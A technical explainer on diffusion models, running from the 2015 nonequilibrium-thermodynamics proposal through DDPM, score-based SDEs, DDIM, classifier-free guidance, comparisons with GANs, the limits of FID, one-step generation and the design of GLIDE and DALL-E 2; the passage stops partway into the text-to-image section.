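# Diffusion models: from the 2015 proposal to DDPM and Stable Diffusion

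## Training a network to remove noise: from the 2015 paper to DDPM

A diffusion model generates images, sound or video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step with a trained neural network. Four researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published the idea in 2015. Diffusion models first matched the best rival methods on small images in 2020, and reached the public in 2022 through the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

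Diffusion models are a kind of generative model, meaning that they learn from examples to produce new data resembling them. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* explains the task with an image of two grey pixels. Each pixel is a number between 0 and 255, so the image can be plotted as a point on a plane. If we plot many images, the points cluster in some regions. The density of the points is a probability distribution, and picking a new point at random, with denser regions more likely, produces a new image. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million dimensions, where nobody can write the distribution down, so a generative model has to learn it from the examples.

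From 2014 the leading method was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to fool a second network that is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. GANs produced the first realistic images, and by 2020 their images were sharp, but they were hard to train and often lost variety. A GAN trained on photographs of many animals might produce only dogs, because convincing dogs can be enough to fool the second network.

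Researchers compare such systems mostly by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. The calculation passes both sets through Inception, a network trained earlier to classify photographs, and keeps 2,048 numbers for each image from one of its last layers. It then reduces each set to a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and compares the two:

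FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the means and covariances match. A generator that draws only dogs scores poorly even if each dog is perfect, because its mean is off and its spread is too small. However, FID does not penalize copying the training images. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, followed a model as it went from producing new images to reproducing its training set, and FID was nearly the same whether they measured it against the training images or against images not used in training.

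### The 2015 proposal

*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) started from a trade-off between tractable and flexible statistical models. A tractable model, such as a Gaussian bell curve, is easy to fit and to sample from, but it cannot describe anything as structured as a photograph. A flexible model that can do so may be defined as p(x) = φ(x)/Z, where φ is any non-negative function that is high for plausible images and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. But computing Z means summing φ over every possible image, so training the model and sampling from it usually require long random simulations that take a lot of computation.

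Their way round this came from nonequilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems that have not settled down. A drop of ink in water begins as a blob whose shape is hard to describe and ends as an even pale blue that a short formula covers. The physics describes every stage in between, and over a short enough interval the change is reversible. The forward process does the same to an image. At each step it shrinks every pixel slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

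x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_(t−1) + √β_t · ε

Here ε is a fresh random number from the standard bell curve, and β_t is the variance of the noise at step t. The list of β values is called the noise schedule. After enough steps, only noise is left, which is easy to sample.

Generation uses the reverse process, which starts from noise and removes it, and this process depends on small steps. Suppose that every original pixel is either black or white and that one very large step adds heavy noise to it. Given the noisy value, the original could still be either, so the distribution over possible originals has two separate peaks and no bell curve fits it. With a tiny step, the previous value must lie very close to the present one. Over such a narrow range, the logarithm of the density is almost a straight line, and multiplying a narrow bell curve by the exponential of a straight line gives another bell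 curve with a shifted centre. The reverse step therefore has the same Gaussian form as the forward step (the paper cites William Feller's 1949 work for this), and a network only has to supply its centre and width. The centre shifts in the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. This direction is the gradient of the log probability density, called the score, which became important again in 2019.

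Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model assigns to the training images. Computing that probability requires an intractable integral over every path by which noise could turn into a given image, so Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues maximised a lower bound on its logarithm. Given an original image and a noisy version of it, the forward process determines the exact distribution of the version one step less noisy, which is also Gaussian. Maximising the bound means minimising the sum, over all steps, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this known Gaussian and the one the network predicts. This divergence has a simple formula for two Gaussians, and the bound's other terms do not involve the network. The network therefore learns a distribution over images by regression, fitting a mean and variance at each step. The team learned the noise schedule from the same bound, but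 noted that a fixed schedule seemed to work just as well.

The model did respectably on digits and synthetic images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it reached a log likelihood of 317 bits (higher is better), compared with 325 for a GAN and 349 for the training images. All three figures come from the same rough estimate, which places a small bell curve on each sample and measures how much density falls on the test images. On "dead leaves", synthetic pictures of overlapping circles that imitate the statistics of natural scenes, the model reached at least 1.489 bits per pixel, improving on the previous best of 1.244. It did less well on photographs. Sohl-Dickstein recalled to Quanta Magazine that one had to squint at the first outputs to see a truck in a coloured blob.

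Diffusion models drew little attention over the next few years. The images looked worse than those of GANs, sampling was far too slow, and Sohl-Dickstein does not think people found the work exciting at the time. In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his adviser trained a network to estimate the score of images at several levels of noise. Song had never heard of diffusion models until Sohl-Dickstein emailed him about the connection between their work. Jonathan Ho, who had recently finished his doctorate at Berkeley, then combined the two lines of work. He was convinced that only great-looking samples would win the field's attention.

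### How DDPM trains its network

In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) kept the forward process from the 2015 paper but changed what the network learns. Their method, DDPM, trains a denoiser, a network that receives a noisy image and its noise level and predicts the noise in the image.

1. Draw an image x_0 from the training set, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1.
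2. Draw a step t at random between 1 and 1,000.
3. Draw Gaussian noise ε, one number for each pixel value.
4. Mix the two: x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.
5. Give the network x_t and t, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared error between its prediction and the true ε.

The mixing formula replaces t separate noising steps with a single draw, because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian. Training can therefore use the steps in any order. In the formula, ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. The formula also connects DDPM to Song's work, because dividing the best possible noise prediction by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) gives the score.

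Ho and colleagues used a noise schedule in which β rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. These values are small enough for the Gaussian argument to hold, and they leave almost nothing of the image at step 1,000. Fixing them also makes one term of the bound a constant that training can ignore. The evidence for this schedule is thin, though. The team picked it from constant, linear and quadratic candidates. They chose 1,000 steps to match earlier work and didn't try other numbers.

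They tested the other choices more carefully on CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the FID of each combination. "Mean" is the centre of the reverse step, the more obvious thing to predict.

| Network predicts | Full bound, learned variances | Full bound, fixed variances | Unweighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.69 | 13.22 | unstable |
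| Noise | unstable | 13.51 | 3.17 |

Fixed variances clearly beat learned ones. Predicting the noise did not help by itself, since its score of 13.51 was no better than 13.22. The large gain came from dropping the bound's weights on each step, which only worked when the network predicted noise. By the paper's formula, with the reverse variance set to β, the full bound counts an error at step 2 about fifty times as heavily as the same error at step 500, so much of the training goes into removing noise too faint to see. Equal weights shift training toward the noisier images, where the network has to determine shapes and composition.

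The architecture is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and expands it again, with direct links that carry fine detail across. It suits a task whose input and output are both full-size images, and one set of weights serves all 1,000 steps. The ablation never replaces the U-Net, however, so we don't know how much it contributed to the result. Ho and colleagues also trained each final model only once and reported the lowest FID reached during training. A difference of 0.3 therefore means little, but a fall from 13.5 to 3.2 is hard to attribute to chance. The FID of 3.17, level with the best GANs of the day, was measured against the training images, as was customary; it was 5.24 against the test images.

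DDPM's likelihoods were less impressive than its pictures. The model needed up to 3.75 bits to encode each colour value of a test image, or 3.70 when trained on the full bound. This improved on the 2015 model, which needed up to 5.40, but the Sparse Transformer, an autoregressive model that predicts an image one value at a time, needed only 2.80. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of DDPM's 3.75 bits described distortions that average about one level on the scale from 0 to 255. A model can evidently encode these imperceptible details poorly and still produce good images.

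### One pixel, worked through

At step 500 of this schedule ᾱ is about 0.079, so √ᾱ is about 0.28 and √(1 − ᾱ) about 0.96. A pixel of 0.5 that meets noise of 1.0 becomes 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 1.0, or about 1.10. To get the pixel back in one jump, we subtract the predicted noise and undo the shrinking:

x_0 ≈ (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · predicted noise) / √ᾱ_t

With a perfect prediction, the answer is 0.5. If the network outputs 0.95 instead of 1.0, the answer is about 0.67. Dividing by 0.28 turns an error of 0.05 into one of 0.17, or about 22 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. From step 1,000, the same jump would multiply the error by nearly 160.

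Ho and colleagues measured a root mean square error of 38 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale when the network predicted clean CIFAR-10 test images in one jump from near step 500. More training would not remove this error, because many different clean images could lie behind the same noisy one. Training with squared error pushes the network to predict the average of those images, which is blurry.

The reverse process removes the noise in small steps instead of one jump. Going from step 500 to step 499, it subtracts only about a hundredth of the predicted noise, so the same error of 0.05 moves the pixel by roughly 0.0005. The network then makes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner image. Each picture takes a thousand passes through the network.

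### Why the network does not simply copy

For a finite training set, the squared error has a best possible solution, and we can write it down. The ideal estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of all the training images, where image x_i gets a weight proportional to

exp(−|x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_i|² / 2(1 − ᾱ_t))

Take a training set of two one-pixel images, 0.5 and −0.5. At step 500, a noisy value of 1.10 gives them weights of 58% and 42%, so the estimate is near the midpoint between them. Suppose the value has drifted to 0.4 by step 100. The weights are now 97.5% and 2.5%, and the reverse process pulls the pixel towards 0.5, which raises the first weight further. The pixel eventually lands on a training image, and the same happens with images of a million pixels. A perfectly trained DDPM would therefore only reproduce its training set. Giulio Biroli, a physicist at the École Normale Supérieure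 in Paris, made the same point in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*: "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize."

New images must therefore come from the network's failure to reach the minimum. To explain why this failure is useful, Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, point to two limits of convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over the whole image. These networks compute each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood (locality) and treat a patch the same way wherever it lies (equivariance). Under these two constraints, the best solution again has an exact formula, but each pixel has its own weighted average over all patches of the training images, so one corner of the picture can move towards a patch from one photograph while the opposite corner moves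 towards a patch from another.

The smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The unconstrained ideal can produce only those two. With neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels, any black-and-white pattern is a valid result if each pixel has the majority colour of its own neighbourhood. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory's predictions by giving their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the two resulting pictures pixel by pixel. They first fitted the patch size to the network at each noise level. The median r², the share of variation that the formula accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and dataset. The formula also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs, which arise because each pixel in the late steps depends on a neighbourhood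 only about five pixels wide, too narrow to show how many legs there already are.

DDPM's own U-Net, however, contains attention layers, which break the locality assumption by connecting distant parts of the image. On a network of that type the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 of the pure copying formula. Biroli calls the theory a very important part of the explanation but not all of it, and Levine and Weiss support this view in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026). They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version, with three pooling layers (the layers that shrink the image), drew new faces. With four it returned mostly copies, and with two it drew distorted faces. These results fit the theory, since pooling widens the neighbourhood. But cutting the number of channels, which doesn't change the neighbourhood,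 made the faces blurry, so locality cannot be the only factor.

Whether a diffusion model copies its training images also depends on how long it is trained. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small grey images of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was at least three times closer than the second nearest. Good samples appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, so a larger training set leaves more time to stop before copying begins. Larger sets still delayed copying when every update used the whole training set, so the number of times a model sees each image does not explain the delay. The paper's explanation is that the ideal score has a smooth part, common to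 all faces, and a jagged part specific to the training images, and that networks learn smooth functions first. DDPM's CIFAR-10 run had 800,000 steps for 50,000 images, or 16 per image. Its network was larger and its optimiser different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the run stopped long before copying would begin.

Marion and Wu found the same proportionality on subsets of CIFAR-10. They also found that larger networks start copying training images sooner but generate better images before then. They consider it largely resolved that large models do not memorise because training stops first. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), by contrast, treats it as unsettled whether diffusion models truly generalise at all. Part of the disagreement is about what "generalise" means. Stopping before memorisation begins explains why the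 images are new but not why they are good, and Marion and Wu want the field to turn to that second question.

*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) joins the two lines of work and gives the best answer so far. It found that the patch theory also predicts U-Nets with attention and diffusion transformers, with an r² of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data, though the match then slowly declines. It also showed that the patch model begins to copy when a noisy patch carries more information about its source than the logarithm of the number of training images, because the patch is then enough to identify one image. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that limit is about 15.6 bits. A patch of fixed size carries more information as the noise clears, so patches have to shrink to stay below the limit.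 Trained networks do shrink the patches they use in this way.

A network may have stored training images even if its outputs include no copies of them. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) notes that models can overfit the training objective while still generating new images. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines models inside the safe interval, where at most 0.1% of ordinary outputs were copies. Repeatedly adding noise to those outputs and removing it raised the share to more than 30%. The same treatment recovered training images from Stable Diffusion, starting from pictures that were not copies. Bonnaire and colleagues relied on counts of copies among first outputs, and such counts give only a lower limit on what a network has stored.

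## Generating and steering images, and the comparison with GANs

A trained denoiser only predicts noise. To generate an image, DDPM runs it in a loop:

1. Start with x_1000, an image made entirely of Gaussian noise.
2. Give the network the current image x_t and the step number t, and take its noise prediction ε_θ.
3. Subtract a small part of that prediction, undo one step of shrinking, and add a little fresh noise z.
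4. Repeat with the next lower t, leaving out the fresh noise at the last step.

In symbols, one turn of the loop is

x_(t−1) = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · z

where σ_t is the width of the reverse step. Ho and colleagues tried two fixed formulas for it, one of them σ_t² = β_t, and got similar results.

The loop adds noise as well as removing it. At step 500 it subtracts about 0.01 times the prediction and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is ten times as much. Over hundreds of steps the fresh noise largely cancels out, because it points in a random direction each time, while the subtractions add up in the same direction. The loop needs the fresh noise because each reverse step is a draw from a bell curve, not just the curve's centre. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, scaled the fresh noise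 down by only 2% and got blurry, smooth pictures.

Large shapes appear first and details last. Ho and colleagues showed this by continuing several runs from the same partly generated face. Runs that split at step 1,000 produced quite different people, but runs that split later shared pose, hair colour and expression, even when the shared image still looked like noise.

The loop is slow because it takes a thousand passes through the network, while a GAN needs only one. On a TPU v3-8, a Google machine roughly equal to eight V100 graphics cards, the thousand passes took 17 seconds for a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images. For 128 images of 256 by 256 pixels, they took 300 seconds, or more than two seconds per image.

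### Scores and differential equations

Ways to shorten the sampling loop came from the other line of work, the score-based models of Yang Song and his adviser Stefano Ermon. They sampled from their 2019 network by moving the image slightly in the direction of the score and adding some noise, repeating this many times at each noise level before going to the next lower one. The samples had an FID of 25.32 on CIFAR-10, far worse than DDPM's 3.17.

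The two kinds of network nevertheless learn the same thing. Given a clean image x_0, the noisy version x_t follows a bell curve with centre √ᾱ_t · x_0 and variance 1 − ᾱ_t. The gradient of its log density is

−(x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_0) / (1 − ᾱ_t) = −ε / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

The network predicts the average ε over all the clean images that could have produced x_t, and averaging the gradient over the same images gives the score of the whole distribution. A noise prediction of 1.0 for a pixel at step 500 therefore corresponds to a score of about −1.04, so the pixel should get darker.

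Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, then let the number of steps go to infinity. The forward process becomes

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

Here f is the steady part of the change, g is the strength of the noise, and dw is a tiny random increment. For DDPM, f is −½β(t)x, which is the shrinking, and g is √β(t). A theorem from 1982 gives the reverse equation, in which time runs backwards:

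dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² · score] dt + g(t) dw

Only the score is unknown, and the denoiser supplies it. DDPM's loop is one way of solving this equation in finite steps. There is also a deterministic counterpart:

dx = [f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² · score] dt

At every noise level, images that follow this equation have the same distribution as images that follow the random one, although their individual paths differ. Half the score term is enough because the other half only offsets the spreading that fresh noise causes.

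Without randomness the path is smooth, so standard numerical solvers can take large steps where it is nearly straight. Song and colleagues used this to cut the number of network passes by more than 90% with no visible loss of image quality. The equation also gives the exact probability of an image, whereas the 2015 method gave only a lower bound.

Their best CIFAR-10 result was an FID of 2.20, better than DDPM and the best GAN without class labels, which scored 2.92. It came from a random sampler with extra correction steps, not from the deterministic equation, and most of the gain seems to be due to other changes. An improved version of the 2019 model had scored 10.87. A new network architecture with the new sampler lowered this to 2.45, continuous noise levels to 2.38, and doubling the network's depth to 2.20.

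### Skipping steps with DDIM

DDIM, which Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Ermon proposed in 2020, follows the deterministic path with an ordinary DDPM network and no new training. At each step it estimates the clean image in one jump and then mixes the predicted noise back in at a lower level:

x_s = √ᾱ_s · (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t + √(1 − ᾱ_s) · ε_θ

The target level s can be any level below t, so the sampler can go from step 500 straight to step 400. The pixel in the earlier example had a value of 1.10, true noise of 1.0 and predicted noise of 0.95. Jumping straight to the clean image gave an error of 0.17. Jumping to step 400 gives an error of only 0.03, which the network can correct in later steps. Very long jumps still fail, because the path bends as the prediction changes.

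Dhariwal and Nichol measured how much image quality fell with fewer steps on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Going from 250 random steps to 25 DDIM steps raised the FID from 4.59 to 5.44 at 256 pixels, and from 2.97 to 5.98 at 128 pixels. Because DDIM's steps aren't random, they could also run it in reverse to turn a photograph into noise, then recover nearly the same photograph from that noise.

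### Guidance and its price

Those scores depend on guidance, which pushes each step towards a requested class. By Bayes' rule, the score of "images of class y" is the score of all images plus the gradient of log p(y | x_t), the log probability that a classifier gives the class. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy images and shifted the noise prediction accordingly:

ε̂ = ε_θ − s · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

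Bayes' rule gives a scale of s = 1. This was too weak with a denoiser trained without class labels. The classifier assigned the finished images only about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, and they did not look like examples of it. Larger values of s raised that probability to nearly 100%. Scaling by s is equivalent to using p(y | x_t)^s, which favours images that are most typical of the class according to the classifier.

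The next table shows the drawback for a denoiser that also receives the class label. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones.

| Guidance scale s | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

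Precision keeps rising while recall falls. FID penalises both faults and is best in between.

This method needs a second network, and an off-the-shelf classifier will not do because it has to read noisy images. It also invites a suspicion. FID and similar measures rely on an image classifier, so following a classifier's gradient might improve the score by fooling classifiers and not by improving the pictures. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier to find out. They trained one denoiser with class labels but hid the label from it in 10 to 20% of cases, so that it learned to predict noise both with and without a class. During sampling they combined the two predictions:

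guided prediction = (1 + w) · conditional − w · unconditional

If the conditional prediction is 0.4, the unconditional one is 0.1 and w is 2, the result is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.0. The difference between the predictions is what the class adds, and the formula exaggerates it. Many programs use an equivalent form, unconditional + scale × (conditional − unconditional), where the scale is 1 + w. The scale in this example is 3, and a scale of 1 means no guidance. A reported value of 3 is ambiguous unless the reader knows whether it refers to w or the scale.

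The trade-off remained without a classifier, so gradients that fool a classifier cannot fully explain it. On ImageNet at 128 pixels, FID fell from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at w = 0.3, then rose to 21.53 at w = 4. Ho and Salimans point out that their method needs two passes per step. When both methods used about the same number of passes, its best FID was 3.02, close to classifier guidance's 2.97. Its main advantage is simplicity, since it changes only one line of the training code.

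Too much guidance makes the images of a class look alike, and at w = 3 Ho and Salimans also saw saturated colours. The example suggests why the colours saturate. The guided prediction of 1.0 is well outside the range from 0.1 to 0.4. At step 500, moving the prediction from 0.4 to 1.0 shifts the estimate of the clean pixel by about 2.1, more than the whole range from −1 to 1, so pixels end up at the extremes. The simplest remedy is to use a smaller w. Others are to apply guidance only at some noise levels, or to clip or rescale the guided estimate so that the pixels stay in range. These correct the colours more directly than the loss of variety, which is a deliberate trade-off of guidance.

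### How diffusion overtook GANs

DDPM had matched the best GANs only on small images. On 256-pixel photographs of bedrooms from the LSUN collection, its larger model had an FID of 4.90, compared with 2.65 for StyleGAN, a GAN from Nvidia. Dhariwal and Nichol, both at OpenAI, suspected that GANs did better because researchers had refined their architectures for years and because GANs could give up variety for fidelity. They addressed both differences, and recomputed the scores of rival models with the same code where they could.

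"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" introduced ADM, a network with more attention heads than DDPM's, attention at more resolutions, and resizing blocks borrowed from BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet. In a test on ImageNet at 128 pixels, these changes together lowered the FID from 15.33 to 12.19 after the same number of training iterations. On bedroom images, ADM beat StyleGAN without any guidance, with an FID of 1.90 against a recomputed 2.35. Comparing ADM with DDPM does not isolate the effect of the architecture, because ADM also used dropout and learned variances.

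On ImageNet, which is much more varied, the new architecture alone was not enough to beat the best GAN. At 256 pixels ADM had an FID of 10.94, well behind the 6.95 of BigGAN-deep, the strongest GAN on that dataset. Guidance lowered ADM's FID to 4.59. With only 25 passes the guided model still scored 5.44, and at 128 and 512 pixels its FID with 25 passes was almost exactly the same as BigGAN-deep's.

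Guidance made ADM's images less varied, lowering recall from 0.63 to 0.52, but this was still far above BigGAN-deep's 0.28. BigGAN-deep kept a small lead in precision, 0.87 to 0.82. Its pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, always showed a person holding the fish, whereas the diffusion model also drew the fish alone. On bedrooms, recall was nearly equal, at 0.51 for diffusion and 0.48 for the GAN, so diffusion's advantage in coverage depends on how varied the data are.

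Diffusion models also beat GANs when training time was similar. The model that scored 4.59 took 962 days of V100 time, several times the 128 to 256 days that Dhariwal and Nichol estimate for BigGAN-deep. But a two-stage version, which generates a small image and then enlarges it, reached 4.93 in 126 days. On photographs of horses, ADM scored 2.57 after 116 days and StyleGAN2 scored 3.84 after 130. These comparisons are the best evidence that the method itself had improved on GANs, though they count only training compute.

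In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023) timed how long several ImageNet models took to generate images at 256 pixels on one A100 graphics card, and asked 100 people to judge whether the images looked like photographs. StyleGAN-XL is a GAN from 2022, and DiT is a diffusion model from the same year that replaces the U-Net with a transformer.

| Model | Type | Parameters | FID | Judged photorealistic | Seconds per 1,000 images |
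|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 85 million | 6.95 | 55% | 27.6 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 166 million | 2.30 | 67% | 64.8 |
| ADM, guided | Diffusion | 554 million | 4.59 | 57% | 17,671 |
| DiT | Diffusion | 675 million | 2.27 | 67% | 3,737 |

StyleGAN-XL closed the gap in quality while using a quarter of DiT's parameters and running 58 times as fast. GigaGAN, a larger GAN from 2023, came close at 3.45 and 65%. The diffusion model MDT was slightly ahead of them all at 1.79 and 69%. So the 2021 result showed that diffusion had beaten the GANs of that time, but it did not establish a limit on what GANs can do.

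The table compares finished systems that differ in size, architecture and training as well as in method. Someone who needed to generate ImageNet images quickly in 2023 could use it to choose a model, but it doesn't show whether a GAN with 675 million parameters would beat DiT, or whether StyleGAN-XL would work well on data less tidy than labelled photographs. A difference of 0.03 in FID is also too small to rank the models.

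### Diffusion in one step

The speed gap has since narrowed a great deal, but running an ordinary diffusion model in one step does not work, because a single step from pure noise produces a blurry average. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the base model had an FID of 2.59 with 50 steps and 291.59 with one.

Most recent work starts from flow matching, a close relative of the deterministic equation. It usually mixes an image and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, and trains the network to predict the velocity ε − x_0. Each training line is straight, but many lines cross at any point and the network learns their average velocity, so generation follows a curved path. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) explains that following this curve takes many evaluations of the velocity.

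*Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) trains the network to predict the average velocity u between two times r and t instead of the velocity v at one instant. Average velocity times elapsed time is the distance travelled, (t − r) · u, and the rate at which this distance grows with t must equal v. Differentiating gives

u = v − (t − r) · du/dt

The network can learn from this identity without simulating any path. Subtracting u from the noise then gives the image in one step. The method, MeanFlow, reached an FID of 3.43 on ImageNet at 256 pixels with one pass and 2.20 with two. DiT needs 500 passes to reach 2.27, because each of its 250 steps requires two passes for guidance.

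*Improved Mean Flows* (2025) started from a small MeanFlow model that already had guidance built into its single pass. A better training objective lowered its FID from 6.17 to 5.68, and making the guidance adjustable lowered it to 4.57. In 2026, *CrossFlow* reported a lower one-pass FID of 1.62, and *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* reported 1.29 for a model trained from scratch.

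The alternative is distillation, which trains a fast generator to imitate a slow one. Dhariwal and Nichol mention an early attempt from 2021 whose one-step images were not yet competitive with GANs. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) distils a pretrained flow-matching model into a generator that takes up to four steps, and finds that more steps did not improve the generator's FID. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) has the lowest FID of this group when a few steps are allowed.

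### How far to trust FID

Nearly all these comparisons use FID, which does not always match human judgment. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues ran the largest test of this in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023). More than 1,000 paid participants looked at one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated, giving 207,000 answers about images from 41 models. Diffusion models fooled people most often on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN bedrooms, and tied with GANs on faces, even though GANs often had better FID scores.

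Stein and colleagues trace the problem to the Inception network. It was trained to sort photographs into the ImageNet classes, and in portraits the features that most affect its output usually lie outside the face. Measuring the same distance with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, brought the ranking into line with human judgement. They also found that a lack of variety did not explain the diffusion models' worse scores.

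This result is compatible with the tie between StyleGAN-XL and DiT, because Stein and colleagues tested averages for whole families of models, while Yang and colleagues compared individual ones. The larger study by Stein and colleagues is better evidence that images from diffusion models of the time usually looked more real, but it doesn't rule out that the best GAN had caught up on one dataset. Yang and colleagues also found that FID mostly agreed with their judges on ImageNet but failed elsewhere. On photographs of churches, Projected-GAN had a better FID than a rival, 1.59 to 1.72, but people preferred the rival's images 57% of the time. Projected-GAN trains with the help of a pretrained image network, which may have made its FID misleadingly good.

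FID can also improve while the generator stays the same. Yang and colleagues selected a GAN's faces to match the mix of classes that Inception assigns to real portraits, which improved the score from 2.81 to 2.65. Some models now train directly on a Fréchet distance. According to *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026), one of them scores better than real photographs on Inception features by exploiting that one measure.

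For this reason, *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) reports an average over five feature networks alongside FID. One-step models with scores between 1.1 and 1.7 are clearly a large improvement on 291.59. But their lead over DiT's 2.27 falls in the range where FID is least reliable, and only a test with human judges could show whether their pictures look better.

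## Text-to-image models: DALL-E 2, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and their computing cost

A denoiser processes the whole image on every pass, so large images require a lot of computation. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of pixels and the computation needed for convolutions. Attention compares every position with every other, so its computation rises sixteenfold. At 512 by 512 pixels, attention over all pixels would involve about 69 billion pairs. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues estimated in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that one of Dhariwal and Nichol's models needed five days on an A100 graphics card to produce 50,000 images, or nearly nine seconds per image.

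The systems of 2021 and 2022 avoided this computation in two ways. GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen generate a small image and then enlarge it, while Stable Diffusion runs the whole diffusion process on a compressed version of the image.

### Generating a small picture and enlarging it

OpenAI's GLIDE, published in December 2021, uses a 3.5-billion-parameter diffusion model to generate a 64-by-64-pixel image. A second diffusion model, with 1.5 billion parameters, enlarges it to 256 by 256. About a third of the first model is a transformer that reads the caption and passes its output to the denoiser's attention layers, so every part of the image can use information from every word.

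*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance as ways of steering a diffusion model towards a caption. CLIP is a pair of OpenAI networks that turn an image and a caption into lists of numbers called embeddings. Its training raises the dot product of the two embeddings when the image and caption belong together and lowers it when they don't, so the dot product's gradient can guide sampling much as a classifier's does. Human judges preferred classifier-free guidance for both realism and match to the caption. They also preferred GLIDE to the original DALL-E, an autoregressive model from early 2021, 87% of the time for realism and 69% for match to the caption. The two models had the same training data and roughly the same training computation, so this is a fairly clean comparison between diffusion and autoregression.

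DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, uses CLIP as an intermediate step. A caption passes through four diffusion models:

1. The prior turns the caption into a CLIP image embedding, which is a guess at how CLIP would encode a suitable picture.
2. The decoder turns that embedding into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels.
3. An upsampler enlarges the picture to 256 by 256.
4. Another upsampler enlarges it to 1,024 by 1,024.

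In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) used small models to test whether the prior is necessary, given that CLIP already produces an embedding of the caption. Feeding the caption's embedding to a decoder trained on image embeddings gave an FID of 16.55. A decoder trained on caption embeddings reached 9.16, and the full system with a prior reached 7.99. Judges preferred the full system to the caption-embedding decoder 57% of the time for realism but only 53% of the time for match to the caption, which was barely outside the margin of error.

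DALL-E 2's main advantage over GLIDE was variety. Judges found its images more diverse 70.5% of the time, though GLIDE was slightly ahead in realism and more clearly ahead in matching the caption. When Ramesh and colleagues increased guidance in GLIDE, its images converged on the same camera angle, colours and sizes. In DALL-E 2, the prior determines the content before the decoder starts, so guiding the decoder improves the rendering without making the scenes more alike.

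The embedding also loses information. DALL-E 2 mixed up the colours in prompts such as "a red cube on top of a blue cube" more often than GLIDE did. It also struggled to write legible words. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that a CLIP embedding records which objects and colours are present but not which colour belongs to which object. Giving the decoder the caption along with the embedding helped little.

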